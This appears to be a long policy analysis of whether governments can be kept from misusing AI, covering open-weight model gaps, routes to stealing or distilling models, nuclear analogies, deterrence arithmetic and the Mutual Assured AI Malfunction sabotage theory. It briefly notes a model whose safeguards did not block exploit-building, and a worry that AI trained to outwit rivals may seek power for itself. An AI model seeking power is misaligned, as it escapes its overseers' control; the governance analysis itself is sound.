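AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly since October 2025. They tested different skills, so both may be right. Each measurement is also imprecise. Epoch AI gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a score of 152 on its general index, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with a range of 155 to 166. The ranges overlap, so the true gap between these two models could be much smaller or larger than six points.

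Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four-month gap would then be closer to eight months. This correction may be too large, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poor host can make a model perform worse.

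Averages also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its July figures did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two private models that in April had improved sharply on their predecessors. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, which was stronger than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, though its safeguards did not block the work at all.

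The largest open-weight models are also hard to run at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips, and cites an industry letter arguing that most people will therefore use such models through cloud companies, which can check customers and keep logs. Needing that many chips is an obstacle for an individual or a small criminal group. It hardly affects a government, since 64 chips are fewer than a tenth of the roughly 750 that the American rules of November 2026 let a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card also catch up with the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

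Most of the leading open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. If those companies stopped publishing models, by choice or on Beijing's orders, new abilities would take longer to reach other governments, but people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

### Many routes and one bottleneck

A government can get an AI ability in at least five ways: it can train a model, steal one, distil one, buy hosted access through an intermediary or download published weights. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance each year of keeping each route closed, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all five stay closed is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, for one year and 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, for three years.

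*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) generalizes this calculation. It assumes that each route opens at a constant rate and that the actor gets the ability as soon as the first one opens, so the rates add up. A route with a 90% chance of staying closed for a year has a rate of about 0.105 a year. Five such routes have a combined rate of 0.53 a year, and the average wait until one opens is 1.9 years.

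These figures assume that the routes are independent, and Commey acknowledges that his model rules out shocks that affect several routes at once. If the same events opened or closed all five routes together, the chance of a year without a breach would be 90% instead of 59%. Over three years it would be 73%, if each year were independent of the last. If no two routes ever failed in the same year, the chance of a year without a breach would be 50%.

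A state's routes to powerful AI are probably linked. A breach at one supplier could expose several developers' models at once, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing could close several routes together. But closing one route may also lead states to try harder on the others, since a government that can no longer download a good model has more reason to steal one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions on published models, on their own, move the problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

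The calculation also treats every route as equally good. Scher doubts that companies can withstand a well-resourced state's hackers, but notes that secrets a state has already stolen might lag behind the frontier. A government that steals an old model, or distils part of a new one, gains some capability, but perhaps less than it wanted.

Better security on some routes does little if another stays open. Suppose that, over a year, defenders have a 99% chance of blocking each of four routes but only a 50% chance of blocking the fifth, the publication of a comparable model. The chance of blocking all five is then 48%, which is lower than if they had a 90% chance of blocking each one. If a comparable model is already public, the chance is zero.

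The most serious objection is that every route except hosted access needs chips under the government's control, so restricting the supply of chips could block several routes at once. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle, since every bomb design needs enriched uranium or plutonium. But chip controls do little once a state has someone else's model. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few.

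### What states have that criminals lack

Unlike a criminal group, an intelligence service can spend years trying to steal a model without having to earn money in the meantime, and its officers need not fear arrest at home. States have long used spies to steal well-protected research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One is a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet espionage undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, would let the key ideas of AI leak to rivals, who would stay close behind.

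Governments can also give orders to their own companies and refuse foreign inspections. Barnett expects states to be especially unwilling to open military data centres and classified research programmes to inspectors. Others would then have to guess whether a secret programme existed, and even an honest government would struggle to prove that it didn't have one.

But money and legal power don't guarantee competence. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied 21 programmes to build gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that domestic politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq. He adds that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. If controls force a programme to make a part itself, the extra work may cause a badly run programme to fail, when it would only delay a well-run one.

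Using AI probably requires less institutional capacity than running centrifuges. A nuclear programme needs factories, rare materials and hundreds of specialists who can keep a secret, whereas Mali needed one consultant with a Claude account. Another scholar has argued that governments find new technology hard to absorb. Allison and Herzog (2025) reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that commercial AI is so common that most states probably have people who already know how to use it. They compare these people to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations.

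Incompetence is still a serious barrier to training a frontier model. Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if several took secret jobs. A weak government that relies on models made elsewhere doesn't need these researchers, but it depends on others to keep those models available.

### Who can restrain a government?

The police can search the offices of a company that breaks the law, but a government that breaks an international agreement faces only other governments. They have to agree that it has cheated and then be willing to act, even if that could mean losing oil contracts, military bases or elections.

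Early nuclear diplomacy shows how such differences can defeat an ambitious plan. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities and their raw materials. As Hatz recounts, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and later scholars attribute the rejection to a Soviet belief that it would lock in American dominance. A proposal to freeze AI development while American companies lead would raise the same suspicion in Beijing.

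Rivals do sometimes share an interest, however. The United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on controlling nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to self-preservation rather than altruism. According to research summarised by Hatz, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

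Great powers have found it easier to agree on limiting third parties than on limiting themselves. The United States and China could therefore plausibly work together to keep the strongest AI models from a small hostile state, but it is much less plausible that either would let the other decide how it may use AI at home. Even a joint effort would leave gaps if one of them was friendly with the small state.

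Barnett thinks refusal to accept inspections and lack of enforcement can be reversed, because governments can change their minds, but he considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better training method. If he is right, enforcement is more likely to improve than dangerous models are to become more expensive to reproduce, though the later states reach an agreement, the more it would have to control.

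### The nuclear record

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, even though the weapons are very valuable to a frightened government and physicists have understood the principles since the 1940s. Allison and Herzog credit a robust set of treaties and inspections with containing their spread. This record is the best historical evidence against the claim that determined states always succeed in acquiring a dangerous technology.

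Pakistan and North Korea are the clearest cases of prevention failing. Both were poor and faced strong foreign opposition, yet both built and tested nuclear bombs. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also ran an illicit network that sold nuclear technology abroad. International inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme until 1991. Allison and Herzog explain that such failures led to broader inspection powers, but usually after a crisis had shown that the old ones were inadequate.

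*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) goes further and argues that technology controls no longer explain why so few countries have the bomb. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Secret American and British government studies had supported the same view. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Centrifuge designs had stayed much the same since the 1960s while ordinary engineering improved, so the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

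Many countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. If Kemp is right, the small number of nuclear states is evidence that governments can choose restraint, but only weak evidence that outsiders can impose it. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls Kemp's article well researched but points out that American experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. The two are also hard to separate. A government may decide that it doesn't want a bomb partly because controls have made building one slow, expensive and likely to attract an air strike.

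The nuclear record therefore partly supports the argument. Supply controls did not stop the governments that most wanted the bomb and could run a competent programme. They slowed programmes down, and may have stopped Libya's altogether because it was so badly run. The claim that prevention only delays states is too strong as a general rule, but it fits the cases that worry governments most.

AI is likely to be harder to control than nuclear weapons in two respects. The first is that it is harder to detect. A state can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the production of uranium and plutonium, which needs large plants or gives off traces. A large AI training run is similarly visible, but a few chips running a copied model look like any other computer.

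The second is warning time. A country with civilian centrifuges still has to make highly enriched uranium and build a weapon, which gives others time to notice and object. A ministry that uses a model to sort tax returns can switch it to identifying dissidents in a day, which leaves others little time to respond.

### Lasting control or time to adapt?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect their controls to work perfectly, but they want governments to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors indefinitely. Toner objects to this aim more than to the individual measures. Both sides are thinking mainly of terrorists. If Toner is right that lasting control would fail against terrorists, it should fail sooner against states, which have more money and more ways to get the technology.

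To explain her objection, she imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Governments would first monitor enrichment plants, then smaller and smaller stocks, and eventually anyone who owned enough land, because of the traces of uranium in the soil. She argues that AI, unlike nuclear technology, does develop this way, since an ability that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later.

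A limit on chips would shrink in the same way. A limit that started at 750 chips would have to fall to a single chip after six years if efficiency tripled each year, and after less than four if it grew sixfold each year. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that controls on a fixed level of ability would affect more and more small actors, perhaps one day including individual citizens.

Barnett describes what lasting restraint might involve. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip. If people learned to train models across many small sites, internet providers might have to look for suspicious data flows. Officials might regularly interview AI researchers about their work. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they might have to switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries check. Barnett regards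 such measures as possible responses to a grave danger, while Toner sees the growing intrusion as a reason to choose another goal.

Toner would use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private at first. She also wants better forecasts, so that defenders can start preparing before the ability arrives.

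The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it sounds. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, often because they are at least as worried about losing control of AI as about terrorists. She thinks they should say so, because people who hear a call for permanent control will reasonably imagine permanent surveillance.

#### The price of extraordinary measures

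Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, criticise strict control more broadly in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 did all three.

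They accept that nuclear controls had some value, but point out that those controls required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments had to build that system only once, whereas AI controls would need constant renewal as models improved. Because adversaries can match the frontier within months, each renewal would have to reach further. These critics of strict control expect officials to restrict chips first, then published weights, then hosted access, and perhaps researchers' foreign travel. They challenge supporters of strict control to say in advance where the restrictions would stop.

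American policy on encryption is their example of how this can go wrong. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that companies build in secret access for the authorities, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

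The comparison with encryption is a good warning about overreach but a poor guide to the danger of AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, and it gave criminals secrecy rather than a new weapon. A model that can help someone make a virus could do harm on a different scale, so waiting for proof could be disastrous. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution when the justification is strong enough. Their better argument is that if a country relies on strict control and neglects its defences, one breakthrough that makes training cheap could leave everyone exposed at once.

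#### Is the buffer long enough?

The four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured leaves very little time to repair a country's power stations and hospitals. The repairs can also help attackers, because once a software company publishes a fix, anyone who compares the old and new code can see what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that had been published but had not yet reached Firefox's users.

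Commey's model shows why defenders' speed matters. Early access to an AI model helps them only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the AI model's public release. Suppose the head start is six months and attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, which is Commey's illustrative assumption. Defenders who need six months on average would then succeed 52% of the time, but those who need two years would succeed only 18% of the time. Doubling the head start to a year would raise the slower group's chances to just 26%.

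Toner concedes that the buffer may not be enough. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. She still considers adaptation the better focus, because even a buffer too short for complete protection may allow some.

Barnett uses many of the same facts to argue the opposite, that governments should be ready to stop dangerous models from being trained because controlling them afterwards would be far harder. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. His case for acting early is strong where a single release could cause a catastrophe, but weak for surveillance and ordinary hacking, because models that can do that work are already public.

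### What a delay is worth

Trying to prevent states from misusing AI may be worthwhile even if it can't fully succeed. People lock their doors even though locks don't stop professional burglars. Whether a control is worthwhile depends on how long it delays the harm, whom it delays and how much it burdens everyone else.

A delay is valuable in itself when the harm would be continuous. If a government would use an AI system to track its critics every day, keeping the system from it for six months gives those critics six months to organise, publish or leave the country. Delaying a single catastrophic attack only postpones it unless somebody uses the time to improve defences or persuade the government not to attack.

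Restrictions must also delay the right people. Commey points out that they slow only those who have no other way to get the ability, and these may be the defenders. In his illustrative case, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, while an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the model to everyone would then help the defender slightly more than the attacker. But he doesn't conclude that developers should release dangerous models, because opportunists with no substitute would gain almost the whole ability and nobody could undo the release. Each of the four policies he compares, from tight control to nearly unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions.

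A control that a major intelligence service can evade may thus be worth keeping because it stops many weaker actors, including poorly organised governments. The burden of a control matters more when it affects millions of honest users and delays its intended target by only a few weeks. The June order against Fable is hard to justify by this standard. Checking who is buying several thousand chips is much less of a burden and could delay a government without its own chip industry for years.

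Extra time helps defence only if someone can use it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at this, because protecting hospitals, schools and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while an order to an AI company needs only one signature. A government could therefore gain six months by imposing restrictions, yet leave its hospitals as easy to attack as before.

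## Deterrence: threatening punishment and denying success

Deterrence aims to persuade a government not to use a dangerous ability, so it can still work after controls on chips and models have failed to keep that ability out of the government's hands. One way to deter is to threaten punishment, for example by promising to freeze the foreign assets of any country that attacks a power grid. The other is denial, which means making an attack so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth trying.

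Threatening punishment deters only attackers who think the victim will identify them, whereas denial works even against attackers whom nobody can identify or frighten. Denial requires constant spending to maintain the defences, while a threat costs little until someone has to carry it out.

### What a threat needs

A threat can deter a government only if its leaders know which acts will bring punishment. They also have to expect that the victim will identify them, can hurt them and would do so. And they need some assurance that they will not be punished if they hold back.

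A nuclear attack meets these conditions much better than a hacking campaign does. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that satellites detect missile launches and that forensic scientists can help trace a nuclear weapon. Nobody could therefore expect to attack the United States with nuclear weapons and escape punishment.

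| What the threat needs | Nuclear attack | Hacking with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for normal behaviour | Most governments spy, and few say which uses of AI they would punish |
| Attribution | Satellites and forensics identify the attacker | Investigators may need months, and the culprit can deny everything |
| Means of punishment | Nuclear weapons that survive the first attack | Sanctions, indictments, hacking in return |
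| Credibility | The victim's survival is at stake | The victim may prefer to protect its trade or avoid a wider conflict |
| Assurance | A country that doesn't attack avoids retaliation | A country already under sanctions may expect them to continue anyway |

Repression at home meets the conditions for deterrence even less well, because any punishment has to come from abroad, and foreign governments seldom suffer enough from the repression to risk much in response.

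### A worked example

The inequality for temptation, s × B > K + p × C, shows how much a policy has to change to alter a decision. Suppose a government values a successful operation at 100 (B), gives it a 50% chance of success (s), would spend 10 on the capability (K), and expects a 30% chance (p) of a punishment whose harm it puts at 100 (C). Its expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 10 − 0.3 × 100 = 10, so misuse is worthwhile for it.

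| What changes | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 − 10 − 30 | 10 |
| The chance of punishment rises to 50% | 50 − 10 − 50 | −10 |
| The chance of success falls to 35% | 35 − 10 − 30 | −5 |
| The chance of punishment rises to 40% and the chance of success falls to 45% | 45 − 10 − 40 | −5 |
| The chance of punishment rises to 50%, but is 30% even if the government abstains | 50 − 10 − 20 | 20 |
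| Success is worth 1,000 and punishment is certain | 500 − 10 − 100 | 390 |

Two small improvements can together deter as much as one large one. But when success is worth 1,000 to the wrongdoer, even certain punishment fails to deter. Defenders would have to reduce the chance of success to below 11% or threaten a much harsher punishment.

The example assumes that the government weighs gains and losses calmly, which is often wrong. A leader who expects a coup or an invasion to remove him anyway has little left to lose. If he thinks he has only a 20% chance of staying in power long enough to suffer the punishment, its average harm to him falls from 100 to 20, and his expected gain rises from 10 to 34. He may also value success more, because it could save him.

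Contractors also complicate deterrence. A contractor risks arrest, but the government that hired him can deny knowing him. Some hackers act without orders, as the students in Changsha may have done. If other countries punish a government for hacking it didn't order, its leaders may conclude that restraint doesn't protect them.

Leaders can also misjudge the odds. Suppose the true chance of success is 35% and the true chance of punishment is 50%, so that the operation would lose 25 on average. A leader whose advisers put the chances at 70% and 10% will expect to gain 50 and go ahead. Defences that nobody knows about therefore don't deter anyone, although they may still defeat the attack. Interests within a government also differ. A security service may win prestige and a larger budget from an operation while exporters and ordinary citizens suffer the sanctions.

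### Can threats restrain hostile governments?

Even governments with a reputation for recklessness seem to fear devastating retaliation. North Korea, for example, first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and has never used one in war.

Making a government give up something it already has, which strategists call compellence, is harder than deterrence. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by November 2026. Demanding that a ministry dismantle a surveillance system it already runs is also compellence, and the threats behind that demand are far weaker.

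Threats of catastrophic retaliation also do little to prevent smaller attacks. In May 2025 India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan, though both countries have nuclear weapons. Most state hacking does far less damage than an air strike, so a threat of massive retaliation against it would be hard to believe.

The United States has usually answered state hacking with indictments and sanctions. In 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, the ransomware that had disrupted British hospitals the year before. He has never stood trial, and North Korea's hackers have remained active. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats after a Russian intelligence service broke into government agencies through SolarWinds software. Microsoft attributes that operation to Midnight Blizzard, the group that Anthropic linked to espionage using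 Claude in 2026.

China may have responded more to pressure, at least for a while. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets. The next year, while Washington was considering sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support such theft. Security companies then reported less of this theft, although the decline had begun before the agreement and American officials later accused China of breaking its word. China had enormous trade with the United States to protect, whereas North Korea had almost none. Years of sanctions can leave a hostile government with little to lose from further ones.

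The record can't show how many attacks governments considered and decided against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving countries with strong hackers. Deterrence could explain this, but they take it as a sign that such attacks are difficult. If they are right, AI could make these attacks more common by making them easier.

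### Finding the culprit

Generous and colleagues worry that AI will make some attacks very hard to trace, including sophisticated hacking and the use of slow-acting biological weapons. If a disease takes weeks to produce symptoms, the attacker has time to leave, and investigators must first work out whether the outbreak was natural. An attacker could also use AI to flood the public with false evidence against someone else.

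According to Gekker and colleagues, the American government usually finds out who was responsible for hacking operations, at least major ones. Proving it in public is harder, because the best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that the government wants to keep secret. The government can respond covertly without public proof. But sanctions hurt more when other countries join in, and those countries may want to see proof.

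When an attacker uses a hosted model, the developer's logs can give investigators evidence they seldom have, including a record of the planning. But the developer is more confident in some conclusions than others. Anthropic had high confidence about the Iranian security units but low confidence about who was recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters, and a government would want better evidence than that before punishing China.

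An attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no such logs, so investigators have to rely on malware, rented servers and payments. AI can make even these less informative, because investigators often recognise hackers by the code they reuse or the mistakes in their English, and a model can rewrite the code and correct the English. Bernardi and colleagues mention model fingerprints, which could help trace a copied model and are harder to remove than ordinary safeguards. A fingerprint might help prove that someone stole a private model, but it would be much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because it would identify the model and not the person running it.

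In the worked example, suppose logs give a 50% chance of punishment and switching to an open-weight model reduces this to 20%. The government goes from an expected loss of 10 to an expected gain of 20. It would still expect a loss after switching only if the open-weight model were so much worse that the chance of success fell below 30%. Developers that publish evidence from their logs therefore make punishment more likely for careless users, but may also drive careful users to models that nobody else can monitor.

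### A deterrence strategy for American AI

Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States say more clearly how it will respond to attacks on its AI industry. Most of the valuable models belong to private companies, and the US government has never said what it would do if a foreign state stole one or sabotaged a data centre. A foreign government might reasonably conclude that the risk of doing so is acceptable.

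The strategy would have two parts. A largely classified document would set out how American agencies should respond to different acts, including the theft of weights, sabotage, attacks on suppliers and the coercion of employees. A short public statement would promise consequences, such as sanctions, without specifying which act would bring which response. This vagueness would let officials choose a proportionate response, but it would also make the threat easier to doubt.

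No American office is responsible for writing such a strategy. Under the proposal, independent researchers would start by grading possible responses, reviewing the government's legal powers and studying how adversaries would interpret a threat. Officials would also have to settle what companies must do to protect themselves and what help they can expect. They would have to word the public statement carefully, because calling AI companies strategic assets shows foreign spies which companies to target and may suggest that the government thinks they are vulnerable.

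The strategy aims only to make attacks less frequent and less severe. Even partial success could discourage some governments from stealing models, which is one way they could obtain a powerful AI. But the strategy covers harm to American AI, while most of the misuse in Anthropic's reports involved people using American AI to do harm. A strategy against misuse would need a different list of forbidden acts. It could easily include attacks on hospitals, but the United States would find it hard to credibly propose a ban on AI-assisted espionage because it conducts espionage itself.

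### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to threaten each other with sabotage, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

Their theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage over all the others. A rival that foresaw this would fear for its survival and try to stop the project. It could secretly sabotage training runs, hack the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start the project.

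Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to describe the temptation to race as supporters of racing see it. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but treating them as amounts gives a rough idea of how sabotage could affect the decision to race. If a lone racer's project fails with probability *m*, and a failed project is worth nothing, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − *m*). This falls below 3, the reward for mutual restraint, once *m* exceeds 25%. So sabotage could discourage a country from racing alone even if it failed most of the time, provided the attempt did not start a war.

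#### Objections

MAIM lacks the clear line that made MAD work. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable event to respond to. AI improves through many training runs and small discoveries, none of which obviously justifies an attack on its own. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that even if rivals agreed on lines, they could not monitor whether those lines had been crossed.

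AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the theory's inventors admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether the researchers inside have found a much better training method. A state could therefore miss a rival's dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the most important projects to have excellent security, perhaps with large numbers of AI systems fixing software vulnerabilities. If hackers and undercover agents could no longer get in, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage a project. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there, and the rival might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

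The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Neither wants a crash, but each can frighten the other only by making a crash more likely.

MAIM can also restrain leaders only if each side believes that the other fears a rival's superintelligence enough to attack. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, published in September 2026, reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" but also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders had warned about losing control of AI, yet regarded calls to slow down as an American bid for dominance. Someone who believes that the winner takes everything has as much reason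 to race as to sabotage a rival, and both governments were rejecting a slowdown.

Even a successful standoff would probably be temporary, since better methods and hardware would eventually let a country make dangerous progress without a large data centre. A standoff could also lead countries to train their AI systems to outwit and overpower a rival, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that such systems would be more likely to seek power for themselves.

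#### Replies

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the claim that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. If they are right, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is more useful to ask how to make the threats less dangerous.

The original proposal included several ways to do this. Governments would tell each other in advance how their responses would escalate, which would make the lines clearer. They would also let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and would build the centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

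These measures would help, but they don't fully answer the objections. Inspectors could visit a declared data centre and still know nothing about a secret one. Countries that trusted each other enough to allow such visits might also be able to agree on limits without threatening sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China.

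Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence outright. An unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too, and they can't say which risk is greater. They think a standoff could buy time for safety research and negotiations, especially if a disaster seemed close.

MAIM also conflicts with other plans for deterrence. It depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable, while the strategy of Gekker and colleagues would discourage foreign states from sabotaging American ones. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and others that likewise relies on threats of retaliation to protect AI infrastructure, so that rival powers can coexist. If the United States deterred China from sabotage, China could no longer restrain American projects as MAIM requires. The United States could try to deter theft while tolerating some sabotage, but no government is likely to announce such a policy.

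#### Why MAIM hardly touches misuse

MAIM could stop a great power from training a future superintelligence, but not a security service from using a model that already exists. Bombing the data centre where a company trained the model wouldn't affect the copies that governments already run elsewhere. The threat also wouldn't be credible, because no great power would risk a war to stop a government such as Mali's from tracking phones.

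The theory matters for misuse mainly in the longer run. Nobody can steal, distil or publish a model that was never trained, so a standoff at the frontier would delay smaller states from gaining new abilities, but it would not affect the abilities they already have.

### Making misuse fail

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm causes wider damage. Chip controls and model safeguards act on the first two links. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "societal adaptation" for measures that act on the later links, on the assumption that a capability exists and some people will misuse it.

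"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, including through threats of punishment. Defence stops a harmful use from causing its initial harm, which lowers the attacker's chance of success. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, which can make success less valuable to the attacker.

#### A cyberattack

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a city's power grid. Avoidance would include better detection of intruders and agreements between countries to prosecute attackers. For defence, the power company could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, and share warnings with other companies. Remedies would include backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid. If the lights came back on within an hour, the group would have caused much less fear than it hoped.

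Remedies can work against spies as well. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that an arms manufacturer keep some false documents on its servers. A foreign government that stole the files could not be sure which designs were real, and might waste months building something that doesn't work.

Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one. If an attack has to get past three defences and has an 80% chance of beating each, it succeeds about 51% of the time. Reducing each chance to 70% lowers this to about 34%. In the worked example, that reduction turns the attacker's expected gain into an expected loss.

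However, an attacker can try again, and AI makes trying cheaper. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose the attacker buys the capability once, makes all three attempts and is punished at most once. If each attempt carries a 30% chance of punishment, the attacker still expects to lose about 3. If each carries only a 10% chance, the attacker expects to gain 35. Denial therefore works much better when defenders notice failed attacks and identify the attackers.

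#### A deliberate epidemic

The same framework applies to biology. Screening orders at DNA companies is a form of avoidance. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of protective equipment would help prevent the first infections from becoming an epidemic. Rapid production of tests, vaccines and drugs would limit the damage if those measures failed.

Generous and colleagues compare a distributed system of rapid countermeasures to traditional civil defence. They aren't sure it would work, and they note that governments have been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never materialise. Biological defences also spread more slowly than software repairs. A company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs testing, factories and people willing to take it. But most of these preparations would also help against natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if nobody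 attacked.

#### Repression at home

Denial works worst when a government attacks its own people, because the government controls the networks and institutions that would have to protect them. Citizens can encrypt their messages, but the Malian platform flags people who do. Encryption protects dissidents much better when it is built into the applications everyone uses, since a government learns little from a list of flagged users that includes most of the population.

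### Do defenders gain from a head start?

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release powerful models in stages and that governments encourage them to offer defensive tools, so that defenders can stay ahead of attackers with older models. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, have already funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

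There is good evidence, including Anthropic's tests of Mythos, that strong models help defenders find software flaws. CBS News reports that American researchers used AI to expose a flaw in WeChat, a Chinese app with more than 800 million users. But Gekker and colleagues warn that cost, a lack of skilled staff and the difficulty of distributing repairs can leave a flaw unrepaired even when a fix exists.

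Suppose a company's model finds 80% of the flaws in its software and its staff repair 60% of those, leaving 52% of all the flaws in place. A better model that finds 90% would reduce this to 46%, while repairing 90% of what the current model finds would reduce it to 28%. A company with too few engineers may therefore benefit more from hiring more of them than from early access to a better model.

AI can also create new weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues point out that companies increasingly use it to write software, and that it may repeat insecure patterns faster than reviewers can catch them. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to have a major effect on cybersecurity in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

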